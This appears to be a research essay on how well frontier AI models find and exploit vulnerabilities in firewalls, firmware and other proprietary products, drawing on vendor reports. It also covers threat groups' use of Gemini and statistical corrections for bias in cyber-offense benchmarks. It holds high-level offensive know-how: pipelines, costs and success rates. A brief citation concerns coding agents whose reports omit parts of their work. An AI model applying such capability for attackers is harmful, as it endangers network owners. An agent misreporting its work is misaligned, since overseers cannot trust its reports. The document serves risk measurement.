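Fortinet's account is the most useful because the company tried frontier models on its products both with and without source code. According to *AI時代における倫理的かつ責任ある製品開発と脆弱性開示、フォーティネットの製品セキュリティポリシーを解説* (2026), a Japanese version of a June company blog post, the testers started without source code because attackers don't have it, and limited themselves to analysing firmware and attacking running products. They combined several AI agents and used models from Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, two programmes that give selected organisations access to models with strong hacking skills.

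This approach turned up few exploitable vulnerabilities, Help Net Security's *Fortinet patches critical FortiOS flaws found with AI help* (2026) reports, but the models were good at comparing firmware versions and at building working demonstrations of flaws that Fortinet had already fixed. Most of the findings came when Fortinet gave the models its source code. Fortinet ran over 100 tests across 30 product families and judged about 40% of the findings to be real vulnerabilities and 30% to be false positives. The other 30% were not exploitable but showed where security could be improved.

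These percentages don't separate the firmware tests from the source-code tests, and Fortinet gives no number for "few". Some of the improvement that Fortinet saw with source code could also be due to timing. By the time the models got the source code, Fortinet's staff had more practice at directing them and may have had better models. F5, which makes gateways for web traffic, saw a large difference between older and newer models on its own code. *Securing our code with frontier AI*, from F5, describes the models of autumn 2025 as inconsistent, with a very high rate of false positives, and the later ones as great.

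Fortinet also benefits from both of its claims. The claim that outsiders find little without the source will reassure customers, and the warning about fixed flaws encourages them to upgrade. The warning has some independent support, since Codex recovered 88 of 100 flaws in CyberBinGym when it had both the vulnerable and the fixed binary.

In October, Fortinet released fixes for five products, including some for flaws found in this testing, and withheld the details until 10 November. Cybernews' *Fortinet critical patches out three weeks before CVEs, sparking pre-disclosure hack fears* quotes a specialist at the security company watchTowr who expected attackers to work out the flaws from the fixes before then. Fortinet warned that AI could cut the time needed to turn a fix into an exploit from weeks to hours or days. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃コード生成はたったの数時間に」 Fortinetが5製品を緊急更新＆警鐘* (2026) notes that the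 warning is a forecast and doesn't show that anyone used AI to exploit these flaws.

Fortinet's November disclosure consisted of 46 advisories (gHale, 2026, *Fortinet Product Fixes Include AI Security Testing*). They covered nearly 100 vulnerabilities, and *Fortinet Patches Nearly 100 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that frontier models helped find many of them. So the models can find flaws in proprietary code, at least for the company that owns it.

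### Other vendors' results

Palo Alto Networks began testing Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the latest models "extraordinarily capable" at finding vulnerabilities and turning them into critical exploit paths.

Vendors that describe the raw output are more reserved. Broadcom gave models the source code of some of its infrastructure software, and most of what they found on a first pass was not exploitable in a live system. Broadcom still calls its final results "jolting". *Finding Vulnerabilities at Scale*, from the firewall vendor SonicWall, reports that a model asked for vulnerabilities in one C source file will flag dozens of issues, most of them theoretical, unreachable or invented. SonicWall built a nine-stage filter to pick out the real ones.

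How findings are filtered can matter as much as which model produces them. In CrowdStrike's *Beyond the Model*, the same class of models produced close to 80% false positives with a generic approach and about 20% with CrowdStrike's own workflow. CrowdStrike sells security software and has a reason to praise its workflow, but a gap this large makes Fortinet's 40% hard to compare with any other company's figure. A poor workflow could also explain why Fortinet's firmware tests found little.

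Vendors have advantages besides source code. Cisco, which scanned 1.8 billion lines of code, says its staff had to supply the models with things such as product knowledge, test equipment and known vulnerability patterns. An outside attacker who stole the source code would still lack most of these.

### Forescout's network stacks

Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets industrial controllers, medical devices, network equipment and other devices communicate over a network. Some were open source and others were available only as compiled code, so the study directly compares the costs of examining each kind.

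Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* describes how the system worked. Code scanners flagged suspicious patterns using 32 rules that the researchers had prepared with help from records of earlier investigations. Agents built on Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flagged code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

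| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Candidates after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 99 |
| Previously unknown vulnerabilities among the 99 | 66 |

About 32% of the candidates were therefore real. The system rediscovered only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws that Forescout used for comparison. That rate may be lower on unfamiliar products, because the team had already studied seven of the ten stacks and used its earlier research to write the rules.

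Automated inspection cost about six times as much for compiled software as for source code and took about twice as long. The tools first had to reconstruct a readable version of the program, which introduced errors and false alarms. Even the higher cost would not deter an espionage group. Inspecting all ten stacks cost $935, so if at least two were compiled and at least one had source code, a compiled stack cost between about $100 and $280 on average.

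Human labor cost far more than the models. Infosecurity Magazine reports about 10 hours of AI analysis followed by 80 hours of manual validation. At $100 an hour, the validation would cost $8,000. Forescout doesn't divide the validation hours between compiled and open-source stacks, so the sixfold difference in model costs may be a poor estimate of the difference in total cost. Forescout's head of research says that AI "did not eliminate the need for expert vulnerability researchers".

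Earlier manual work took about nine months, but the speedup is smaller than these figures suggest. The 90 hours exclude the time Forescout spent building the system, and the earlier project covered more stacks.

### Finite State's firmware images

Finite State (2026), a company that sells firmware analysis, announced results from six months of work on 35 firmware images from Linux routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and simpler devices without a full operating system. The researchers unpacked and decompiled each image, had language models search it for flaws, and then tried to prove the flaws by attacking the vendor's compiled program in an emulator.

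The models produced 802 possible command and code injections that passed a first round of checks, and the team demonstrated 68 of them (8.5%). The team also demonstrated memory-corruption exploits, which made up over half of the total of more than 140.

Some of the other 734 candidates may be real flaws in services that wouldn't start outside the device. Finite State lists emulation, complex conditions for running the code and unusual processors among the obstacles to proving a flaw. The 8.5% is therefore a minimum for the share of candidates that are real flaws, and a fair measure of the share the team could prove.

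These figures come from a press release for a conference talk. The release doesn't break down the results by type of device, so the total could combine very good results on home routers with bad ones on industrial controllers.

### A flaw in Palo Alto's PAN-OS

One case does involve a corporate firewall and an outsider without source code. In *When Your VPN Opens Your Network*, Jaiswal describes how Claude Opus 4.6 helped him find CVE-2026-0265, a flaw in PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. Jaiswal works at Hacktron, a security company, and his background is in web applications.

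Jaiswal used the product's virtual edition. The model did much of the setup, some of it without supervision, and worked out how the product's programs fit together. He thought setup was one of the areas where the model helped most, because researchers usually find it slow and boring. The models in ReproBench did worse, and most runs never got the real firmware working, but those models had no human expert and, in most cases, no virtual edition.

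Jaiswal chose which part of the product to examine, and the model found the flaw there within minutes. He at first took it for a false positive, then checked it himself. His choice of where to look matters because a fully autonomous agent might have spent its time on a less promising part of the product.

Jaiswal also chose not to pursue memory-corruption flaws. He had previously built such an exploit for Ghostscript, an open-source program, by supervising the model heavily. In his view, open source and a proper debugging environment help language models a great deal, and he would have to do much more reading and supervision to build one for a closed product over a network.

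The case shows that a skilled person working with a model can find a serious flaw in a major firewall, but it doesn't give a success rate. Jaiswal also set up products from F5 and Fortinet, and researchers rarely write at length about products in which they found nothing.

### What attackers have tried

ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* reports that Google saw a threat group, UNC2814, use its Gemini model to research flaws in TP-Link router firmware that would let an attacker run code remotely. The group also asked about software for OFTP, a file-transfer protocol. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked.

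This is good evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of ability, since the report mentions no new TP-Link flaw and no break-in that resulted from the research. Google can also see only what attackers ask its own models, so it would have no record of a group that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

The same report covers what Google believes is the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but needed a valid username and password. Google doesn't think the attackers used Gemini, but it has high confidence that they used an AI model, partly because the code had a textbook style, many explanatory comments and an apparently made-up severity score. These features suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't establish how much of the work of finding the vulnerability it did by itself.

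### What the counts measure

| Case | Target | Source code | What people did | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | Its own products | Without, then with | Tested and validated the models' leads | Findings that Fortinet judged to be real |
| Forescout | Ten network stacks | For some targets | Wrote rules, guided tests, validated findings | Confirmed flaws |
| Finite State | 35 firmware images | No | Built and ran the analysis pipeline | Flaws demonstrated by an attack |
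| Jaiswal | PAN-OS, virtual edition | No | Chose where to look, checked the flaw | One flaw |
| UNC2814 | TP-Link firmware, OFTP software | Not stated | Prompted the model | Attempts only |

Nearly all of these reports come from companies with something to sell, and none is a controlled experiment. Fortinet and Forescout mainly counted flaws that exist. Finite State counted flaws that somebody could exploit, a harder test that produces a lower percentage. An exploitation benchmark usually tests whether the model can exploit flaws chosen in advance, so it has a fixed number of tasks and a meaningful failure rate. A search for new flaws has no comparable failure rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the product contains.

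The choice of model adds more uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* reports that the security company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same three open-source packages. The models flagged 121 distinct issues in total, but only one of these appeared in all three models' results. Echo ran each model once, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Even so, one model's failure to find anything in a firewall is weak evidence that another would fail too.

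Echo also ran automated tests on 55 of the more serious findings, and 42 passed (76%). Finite State's rate was 8.5%, but the difference can't be attributed to open source alone. Echo had already discarded most of its initial findings and then tested only those rated High or Critical. It was also testing software libraries, which are much easier to run than a car's electronics.

### Are appliances harder or easier?

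Appliances could plausibly be harder for a model than open-source targets, because the model lacks the source code and the usual debugging tools. They could also be easier, because many of the flaws that attackers exploit in them are simple mistakes, such as failing to check a user's input or permissions.

Fortinet's results are the best evidence for the first hypothesis, despite the problem with the order of the tests. Forescout's higher costs for compiled code and Jaiswal's decision to avoid memory corruption also support it. Access also limits how widely anyone can search. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that its AI system confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Nobody could license and set up 3,915 commercial products in that time. The limit on access matters less to an espionage group that only wants to get into one brand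 of firewall.

The PAN-OS case supports the second hypothesis, since the model found the flaw within minutes once Jaiswal told it where to look. Forescout's system also found a very simple flaw in a discontinued wireless access point, which had administrator credentials that nobody could change. Google attributes the two-factor flaw to a developer's mistaken assumption, hard-coded into the software. Its researchers think language models are better at spotting such errors than fuzzers, which mostly look for crashes.

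Other evidence weakens the second hypothesis. Forescout's system was best at finding memory errors and had more trouble with logic or design mistakes. Google warns that frontier models still struggle with complex authorization logic in enterprise software. A corporate VPN gateway that supports several login methods contains a lot of this logic, so a missing check could be hard for a model to find even if it is easy to exploit.

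The labels in security advisories don't settle the question either. Security NEXT's *「FortiOS」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) describes three critical flaws in Fortinet's November disclosure, two in authentication and one in handling numbers. The authentication flaws may be weaker support for the second hypothesis than their label suggests, because one affects only certain configurations with linked or automatically scaled firewalls and the other is in a routing service. Neither resembles a login page that lacks a password check. If the models found them only by reading the source, they would support the first hypothesis at least as well.

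I think both hypotheses are partly right because they apply to different stages of an attack. Missing source code makes a flaw harder to find, but a simple flaw is easier to exploit once found. For zero-days, the difficulty of finding the flaw probably matters more, as it seems to have done in Fortinet's firmware tests. For known vulnerabilities, patch diffing often makes the flaw much easier to find. Most container benchmarks test known vulnerabilities, so Fortinet's remark about reproducing fixed flaws is more relevant to them than its disappointing search for new ones.

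That remark didn't include a number, but Fortinet could measure one fairly cheaply. It could choose 40 flaws it has already fixed, then give one group of agents the vulnerable and fixed firmware and another group the source code of both releases. If both groups used the same model, time limit and oracle, the difference in the number of working exploits would show how much the missing source code matters on a corporate firewall. A third group could get only the vulnerable firmware and the public advisory, like an attacker without access to the fixed release.

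## Estimating how far the missing products bias benchmark scores

Correcting a benchmark score for missing products requires three numbers: the score on the products the benchmark covers, the share of attacks on products it doesn't cover, and the ratio between success rates on closed and open targets. The experiment suggested for Fortinet would supply the ratio. Rough values for the other two already exist, and they are enough to work out how wrong a score could be before anyone measures the ratio.

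### The bias formula

Suppose a tester sorts targets into classes, such as WordPress plugins, business suites and firewalls, and labels each class k. Three numbers describe each class:

- b_k is its share of the benchmark's tasks.
- a_k is its share of the reference distribution for a given attacker.
- p_k is the model's success rate against it.

With Σ meaning a sum over all classes, the published score, the rate the attacker would see and the difference between them are:

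benchmark score = Σ b_k p_k

attacker-weighted rate = Σ a_k p_k

bias = Σ (b_k − a_k) p_k

A positive bias means that the benchmark overstates the model's success against this attacker's targets. The table works through an example with invented numbers.

| Class | Benchmark share | Attacker share | Success rate | Contribution to bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | 100% | 30% | 60% | +42.0 |
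| Proprietary business software | 0% | 35% | 50% | −17.5 |
| Appliances | 0% | 35% | 30% | −10.5 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | +14.0 |

The published score is 60% and the attacker-weighted rate is 46%, so the bias is +14 points. If the model instead succeeded against 90% of appliances, the bias would be −7 points, and the benchmark would understate the danger. If it succeeded against 60% of every class, the bias would be zero, even though 70% of the attacker's targets are missing from the benchmark. A difference between the benchmark's mix of products and the attacker's biases the score only when the model's success rate varies by class.

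The formula can also miss bias within a class. The CVE-Bench tasks that Zhu and colleagues label "business management" all involve open-source programs. A tester who put SAP and Oracle products in the same class would count them as covered, and would underestimate the bias if those products are harder to attack.

### Reweighting and empty classes

When a benchmark has at least a few tasks in every class, the tester can correct for its mix by weighting each class's score by the attacker's share instead of the benchmark's. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and pollsters use it when, for example, their sample contains too many pensioners.

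The following example uses real success rates from CyberBinGym, the benchmark of compiled open-source programs. Wijayadi and colleagues used CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as a guide to how common each type of memory error is, but deliberately included more of the rare types because these require different skills. The last column below is an invented mix in which the most common type makes up a larger share.

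| Type of memory error | Tasks | Exploited by Codex | Illustrative mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside a block of memory | 40 | 4 | 70% |
| Use of memory after its release | 20 | 6 | 20% |
| Invalid pointer | 15 | 8 | 4% |
| Invalid release of memory | 10 | 1 | 2% |
| Missing initialisation | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| Confusion of data types | 6 | 0 | 2% |

Codex exploited 20% of the tasks, but its score with the illustrative mix is about 16%. Most of the drop comes from invalid pointers, the category where it did best, because they count for much less in that mix.

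Correcting for an unrepresentative sample can change a result very little. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares coding agents' reports with the work they did, oversampled high-importance items, which made up 63% of the sample but 57% of the population. Reweighting the sample using 20 groups, with weights from 0.88 to 2.38, changed the paper's main measure by 0.0085.

The method fails when b_k is zero, because the weight for a class is a_k divided by b_k. An empty class also has no success rate to multiply by the weight. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), which covers methods for applying a study's results to a different population, warns that empty groups quickly become a problem when there are many of them. It describes a partial remedy, a statistical model that pools information across groups. This works tolerably well for a missing type of WordPress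 plugin, because the benchmark contains similar ones. For firewalls, the model would have to assume that results on open-source software carry over to closed appliances, which is what it was meant to test.

### Bounds on the true rate

Even without data on the missing classes, a tester can calculate the highest and lowest possible attacker-weighted rate. Let m be the missing share, the part of the reference distribution for which the benchmark has no tasks. Let s be the score on the covered classes after reweighting, and q the unknown success rate on the missing ones. Then:

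true rate = (1 − m)s + mq

The model's success rate on the missing targets, q, is between 0 and 1, so the true rate lies between (1 − m)s and (1 − m)s + m, a range of width m. Running more tasks on the covered products makes s more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

The table assumes a hypothetical score of 60% on the covered classes. The shares come from Google's and VulnCheck's counts of exploited flaws, and the arithmetic is the author's own.

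| Missing products | Reference distribution | Missing share | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge devices | All 2025 zero-days | 14/90 (16%) | 51% | 66% |
| Security and networking products | All 2025 zero-days | 21/90 (23%) | 46% | 69% |
| Edge devices and security appliances | Espionage zero-days | About 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Edge devices and enterprise software | Ransomware and extortion flaws | 22/39 (56%) | 26% | 83% |
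| Edge devices and enterprise software | Flaws used by state-sponsored and other named groups | 35/52 (67%) | 20% | 87% |
| All enterprise products and desktop operating systems | All 2025 zero-days | 67/90 (74%) | 15% | 90% |
| All enterprise products and all operating systems | All 2025 zero-days | 82/90 (91%) | 5% | 96% |

If firewalls and similar products are the only ones missing from the benchmark, a score of 60% is still a fair guide to how a model would do on the zero-days of 2025 as a whole. On the zero-days used for espionage, a model with that score could fail most of the time or succeed most of the time. If operating systems and enterprise software are missing too, the range of possible success rates is so wide that the score is almost useless by itself.

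The broadest rows overstate the gap somewhat because they count every operating system and enterprise product as proprietary, even though Android, the Linux kernel and some enterprise programs are largely open source. The row with desktop systems excludes the 15 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted in mobile operating systems, but it still includes any in desktop Linux.

The missing share also depends on the benchmark. ExploitGym has Linux kernel and V8 tasks, so it covers some of the flaws in operating systems and browsers. CVE-Bench contains only web applications, so at most 22 of Google's 90 zero-days could resemble its tasks. Those 22 were in enterprise products other than security and networking ones. Even if all 22 did resemble its tasks, the missing share would be 76%.

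A tester can apply the same bounds to types of flaw. Charrier and colleagues attribute roughly 35% of the 2025 zero-days to memory corruption. CyberBinGym covers only that type, so it leaves out the types behind the other 65% or so. If Codex's 20% is taken as its score on memory errors, its rate across all types could be anywhere from 7% to 72%. The upper half of that range is worth considering because Charrier and colleagues report that SQL and command injection were common in web-facing enterprise appliances, and these flaws are often easier to exploit than memory errors.

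### The uncertainty in the missing share

The espionage figure of 50% comes from a small number of cases. Computer Weekly reports that Google firmly attributed 12 of the 2025 zero-days to states and linked three more to China with less confidence. The Record counts 15 that state espionage groups used or probably used. If "just over half" means eight of 15, the share is 53%, and reclassifying one flaw would change the share by about seven points.

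Next year's attacks won't have exactly the same mix. If the 15 cases are a random sample of what espionage groups exploit over several years, a standard 95% interval for the share m runs from 27% to 79%. With s at 60%, the lower share gives a range of 44% to 71% for the true rate, and the higher one gives 13% to 92%. The table's range of 30% to 80% therefore greatly understates the uncertainty. A tester who wants to allow for the small count should publish the ranges for a low, a middle and a high value of m.

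The sample probably isn't random either. Computer Weekly reports that 42 zero-days have an attributed user, fewer than half of the 90. If analysts find it harder to identify attackers on edge devices, where detection is poor, the attributed cases contain too few edge flaws and the true m is higher. A well-known spy group that always attacks the same brand of gateway would cause the opposite error, since analysts recognise its work more easily.

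### Adding a few appliances

Including some appliance tasks means the class is no longer empty, but the reweighted score may be very imprecise. Suppose a benchmark has 95 open-source tasks and five firewall tasks, and firewalls make up half of the reference distribution. Each firewall task then gets a weight of 10 and each open-source task about 0.53, so one lucky success on a firewall task raises the score by 10 percentage points.

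The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting. If w is the weight of each task, then:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the sums run over tasks instead of classes. If all the weights are equal, the result is the number of tasks. In this example the result is 19, so the 100 weighted tasks are about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 22.

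Adding 15 more firewall tasks raises the effective sample size to 66 and cuts the margin to about 12 points. Adding 15 more open-source tasks would leave the margin at 19 points. A benchmark author who cares about espionage should therefore spend the next month on firewall tasks, even though each takes far longer to prepare than a WordPress plugin task. For the illustrative mix of memory errors in CyberBinGym, where no weight is above 1.75, the effective sample size is still 69 out of 100.

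Five firewall tasks also provide little information about a model's success rate on firewalls. If a model succeeds on two of them, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 5% to 85%, only slightly narrower than the 0% to 100% range used in the bounds for a missing class. Eight successes out of 20 would narrow the interval to between 19% and 64%.

Using fewer, broader classes keeps the weights from becoming extreme. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) estimated an average from incomplete data both by weighting each case separately and by grouping cases into a few categories. Grouping removed less of the bias, but its estimates were closer to the truth overall because they varied less. For a small benchmark, one class for all corporate gateways is probably better than separate classes for Fortinet, Cisco and Ivanti with two tasks each.

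### Narrowing the bounds

A success rate of zero on every missing product is an unlikely extreme, and so is 100%. A tester who is willing to estimate how the closed products compare with the open ones can get a narrower range. Let r be the success rate on the missing classes divided by the rate on the covered ones, so that q = rs. The true rate becomes:

true rate = s × (1 − m(1 − r))

The next table uses the same hypothetical score of 60%.

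| Missing share | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 49.5% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% |
| 74% | 26.5% | 37.7% | 60.0% | 71.2% |

With half of the targets missing and r anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25, the true rate lies between 37.5% and 67.5%, a range of 30 points instead of 50. If good evidence put r between 0.5 and 1, the range would narrow to 15 points, and the benchmark could overstate the model's success but not understate it.

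There is no good evidence yet for the value of r, and dividing one benchmark's score by another's doesn't give a meaningful estimate. Codex with GPT-5.6 exploited 20% of the CyberBinGym programs without source code, and GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the ExploitGym tasks with source code. The ratio is about 1.5, but this doesn't show that removing the source code helps, because the models, flaws and protections all differ.

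Intuition is also a poor way to estimate r, so the effect of withholding source code needs to be measured. Wijayadi and colleagues tested whether a description of the flaw helps an agent that has only a binary. On 50 tasks, Codex exploited 24% without descriptions and 20% with them. The difference may well be chance, but there is no sign of the large benefit that seemed likely.

Some evidence suggests that the lowest bound is too low. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) tested agents on 20 closed-source Windows components that other programs can call, which had 64 vulnerable entry functions in total. Codex with GPT-5.4 found 61 of them, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 49, and the paper's own specialised system found all 64. The systems each produced between 2 and 17 false positives. These are discovery rates, so they can't replace q in a formula about exploitation, but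 they make it unlikely that an agent would fail against every proprietary Windows component. Windows components are closer to class B software than to firewalls.

Statisticians in other fields narrow such bounds similarly. *Partial Identification of Mean Achievement in ILSA Studies* (2025) estimates average scores in international school tests when some pupils didn't take part. It uses a low and a high percentile for the absent pupils instead of the lowest and highest possible scores. It also calculates the bounds separately for groups of schools and averages them, weighted by enrolment. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, get tighter bounds by assuming that the distribution of scores in the whole population has a certain shape, such as a symmetrical one. The narrower range depends on an assumption in each case, as does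 a range for r.

Testing some of the missing products requires no such assumption. If half of the missing targets are appliances with virtual editions, testing a representative sample of them would reduce an unknown share of 50% to 25%. The bounds would narrow by the same amount, apart from sampling error in the new results.

*An Evaluation of Bounding Approaches for Generalization* (2018) discusses an easier option, redefining the population. A benchmark author can say that the score applies only to open-source web applications. The missing share is then close to zero and the score is quite precise, but readers can no longer use it to answer questions about ransomware or espionage.

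### Does a benchmark need to be representative?

A benchmark developer could object that representativeness doesn't matter if hacking is a general skill. The benchmark would then measure that skill, and a model that improves on WordPress plugins should also improve on firewalls. Similarly, school exams don't contain a random sample of the problems that people meet at work, yet students who do well on exams tend to do better at work too. How far this argument holds depends on whether the goal is to estimate risk, rank models or follow progress over time.

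The argument fails for estimates of risk, because a general skill could make a model better at everything without making it equally good at everything. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared domains by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at it 50% of the time. The horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Firewalls and WordPress plugins are surely more alike than those domains, but a shared skill still doesn't imply a similar success rate.

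Risk estimates use the success rate directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and espionage. In simplified form, each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of each step, since an attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues asked experts, and language models imitating experts, how a given score on two benchmarks would change each factor. The benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

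Suppose one of the steps is breaking into the victim's network with an exploit, and a benchmark score of 60% is used as the probability for that step. If the true probability for an espionage group's targets is 30%, the estimated harm is twice what it should be. Varying the probability from 30% to 80% changes the estimate by a factor of 2.7, before accounting for uncertainty about the number of attackers or the damage.

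The method can correct some of the bias, because an expert could allow for missing firewalls when turning a score into a probability. But a benchmark score includes no reminder to do so. Murray and colleagues assume that benchmark results are informative about skills the benchmarks don't test, such as social engineering, and acknowledge this as a limitation. They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

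Rankings are more robust than scores. Suppose model X beats model Y by d points on the covered products, and the missing products make up a share m of the full mix. The order on the full mix changes only if Y leads on the missing products by more than d(1 − m)/m. That lead must be more than three times d if m is 23%, more than d if m is 50%, and more than a third of d if m is 75%. GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 23 points in Irregular's tests, so the missing products are unlikely to reverse that order, though they could easily reverse a three-point lead.

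Research on image recognition supports the distinction between score levels and rankings. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews studies that used new images to repeat tests from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Accuracy often fell sharply, but the order of the models stayed much the same. In one comparison from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place.

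Model rankings are less stable when the new images look very different. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on two close variants, but only about 0.6 for sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult pictures. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) tried to predict accuracy on real-world image datasets. For all but one, accuracy on the other real-world datasets added predictive information beyond the ImageNet score. By analogy, adding a score on a few commercial gateways to the CVE-Bench score would probably improve predictions about other gateways.

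Firewalls could be more like the sketches than the close variants. In SRE-Bench, anti-analysis software, a common feature of proprietary software, was enough to reverse the order of two leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on programs without it but did much worse than Sol on programs with it. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than individual measurements, but says there is still little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead.

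A benchmark with a biased mix of products can still show the trend if success on open and closed products rises at a similar pace. METR's data up to March 2025 gives some reason to expect this. Time horizons for computer use were far shorter than those for software, but they doubled about as fast and were roughly two years behind. Self-driving was an exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months compared with two to six months for software and reasoning. So a benchmark of open-source flaws may show how fast models are improving against firewalls, but it can't show how good they already are or whether the lag is short or long.

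Even a good trend stops being informative when the benchmark saturates, as CVE-Bench has for OpenAI's models. Suppose a model's successor raises the success rate on open-source tasks from 95% to 97% and the success rate on firewalls from 20% to 60%. The published trend would be nearly flat while the danger to firewalls rises sharply.

Published CVE-Bench scores can also rise because the test changed, so a trend line through all of them would not measure model improvement alone. *CyberEvolver* (2026) explains that version 2.0 fixed validity problems in the original, and that version 2.1.0 replaced file upload, one of the eight accepted outcomes, with running code on the server. OpenAI's published result for GPT-5.3-Codex used the first version and only 34 of its 40 tasks.

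### Attempts to weight scores by real attacks

Researchers have taken some steps towards weighting hacking benchmarks by what attackers do. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) reviewed such benchmarks and found that researchers typically assign each task to a category in a public scheme, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. They didn't show how much of a hacking field their tasks cover, so a benchmark can label every task and still leave out most of what attackers exploit.

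The nearest thing to a weighted benchmark is Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied over 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven typical kinds of attack and weighted individual techniques by how common they are in practice. They compare the approach to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a basket of goods people actually buy.

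Their main results are nevertheless unweighted. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 11 of 50 private challenges. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. If the four areas count equally, the average is 22%. If exploitation counts for 70% and the others for 10% each, it is 12%. These weights are invented, but they show that changing the weights can nearly halve the same model's score.

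Weighting a benchmark by attack technique also can't show that firewalls are missing from it, because ATT&CK has one technique for attacking any internet-facing program, whether it's a WordPress plugin or a VPN gateway. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) built 100 test prompts from common ATT&CK techniques. They cover eight stages of an attack, including reconnaissance and stealing passwords, but not initial access, the stage in which intruders exploit edge devices.

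CyberBinGym's mix of memory errors follows real data more closely because it is partly based on CVE records. But those records include every published flaw, exploited or not, and the benchmark's programs are all open source. None of these projects weights its scores by the products that espionage or ransomware groups attack.

A benchmark author could begin estimating the bias without new experiments by publishing the number of tasks and successes for each type of product. Readers could then apply their own weights, as the CyberBinGym figures allow for memory errors. The author could also take a list of exploited products and count how many the benchmark includes. CVE-Bench includes none of the three business platforms in which Mandiant most often found exploited flaws in 2025.
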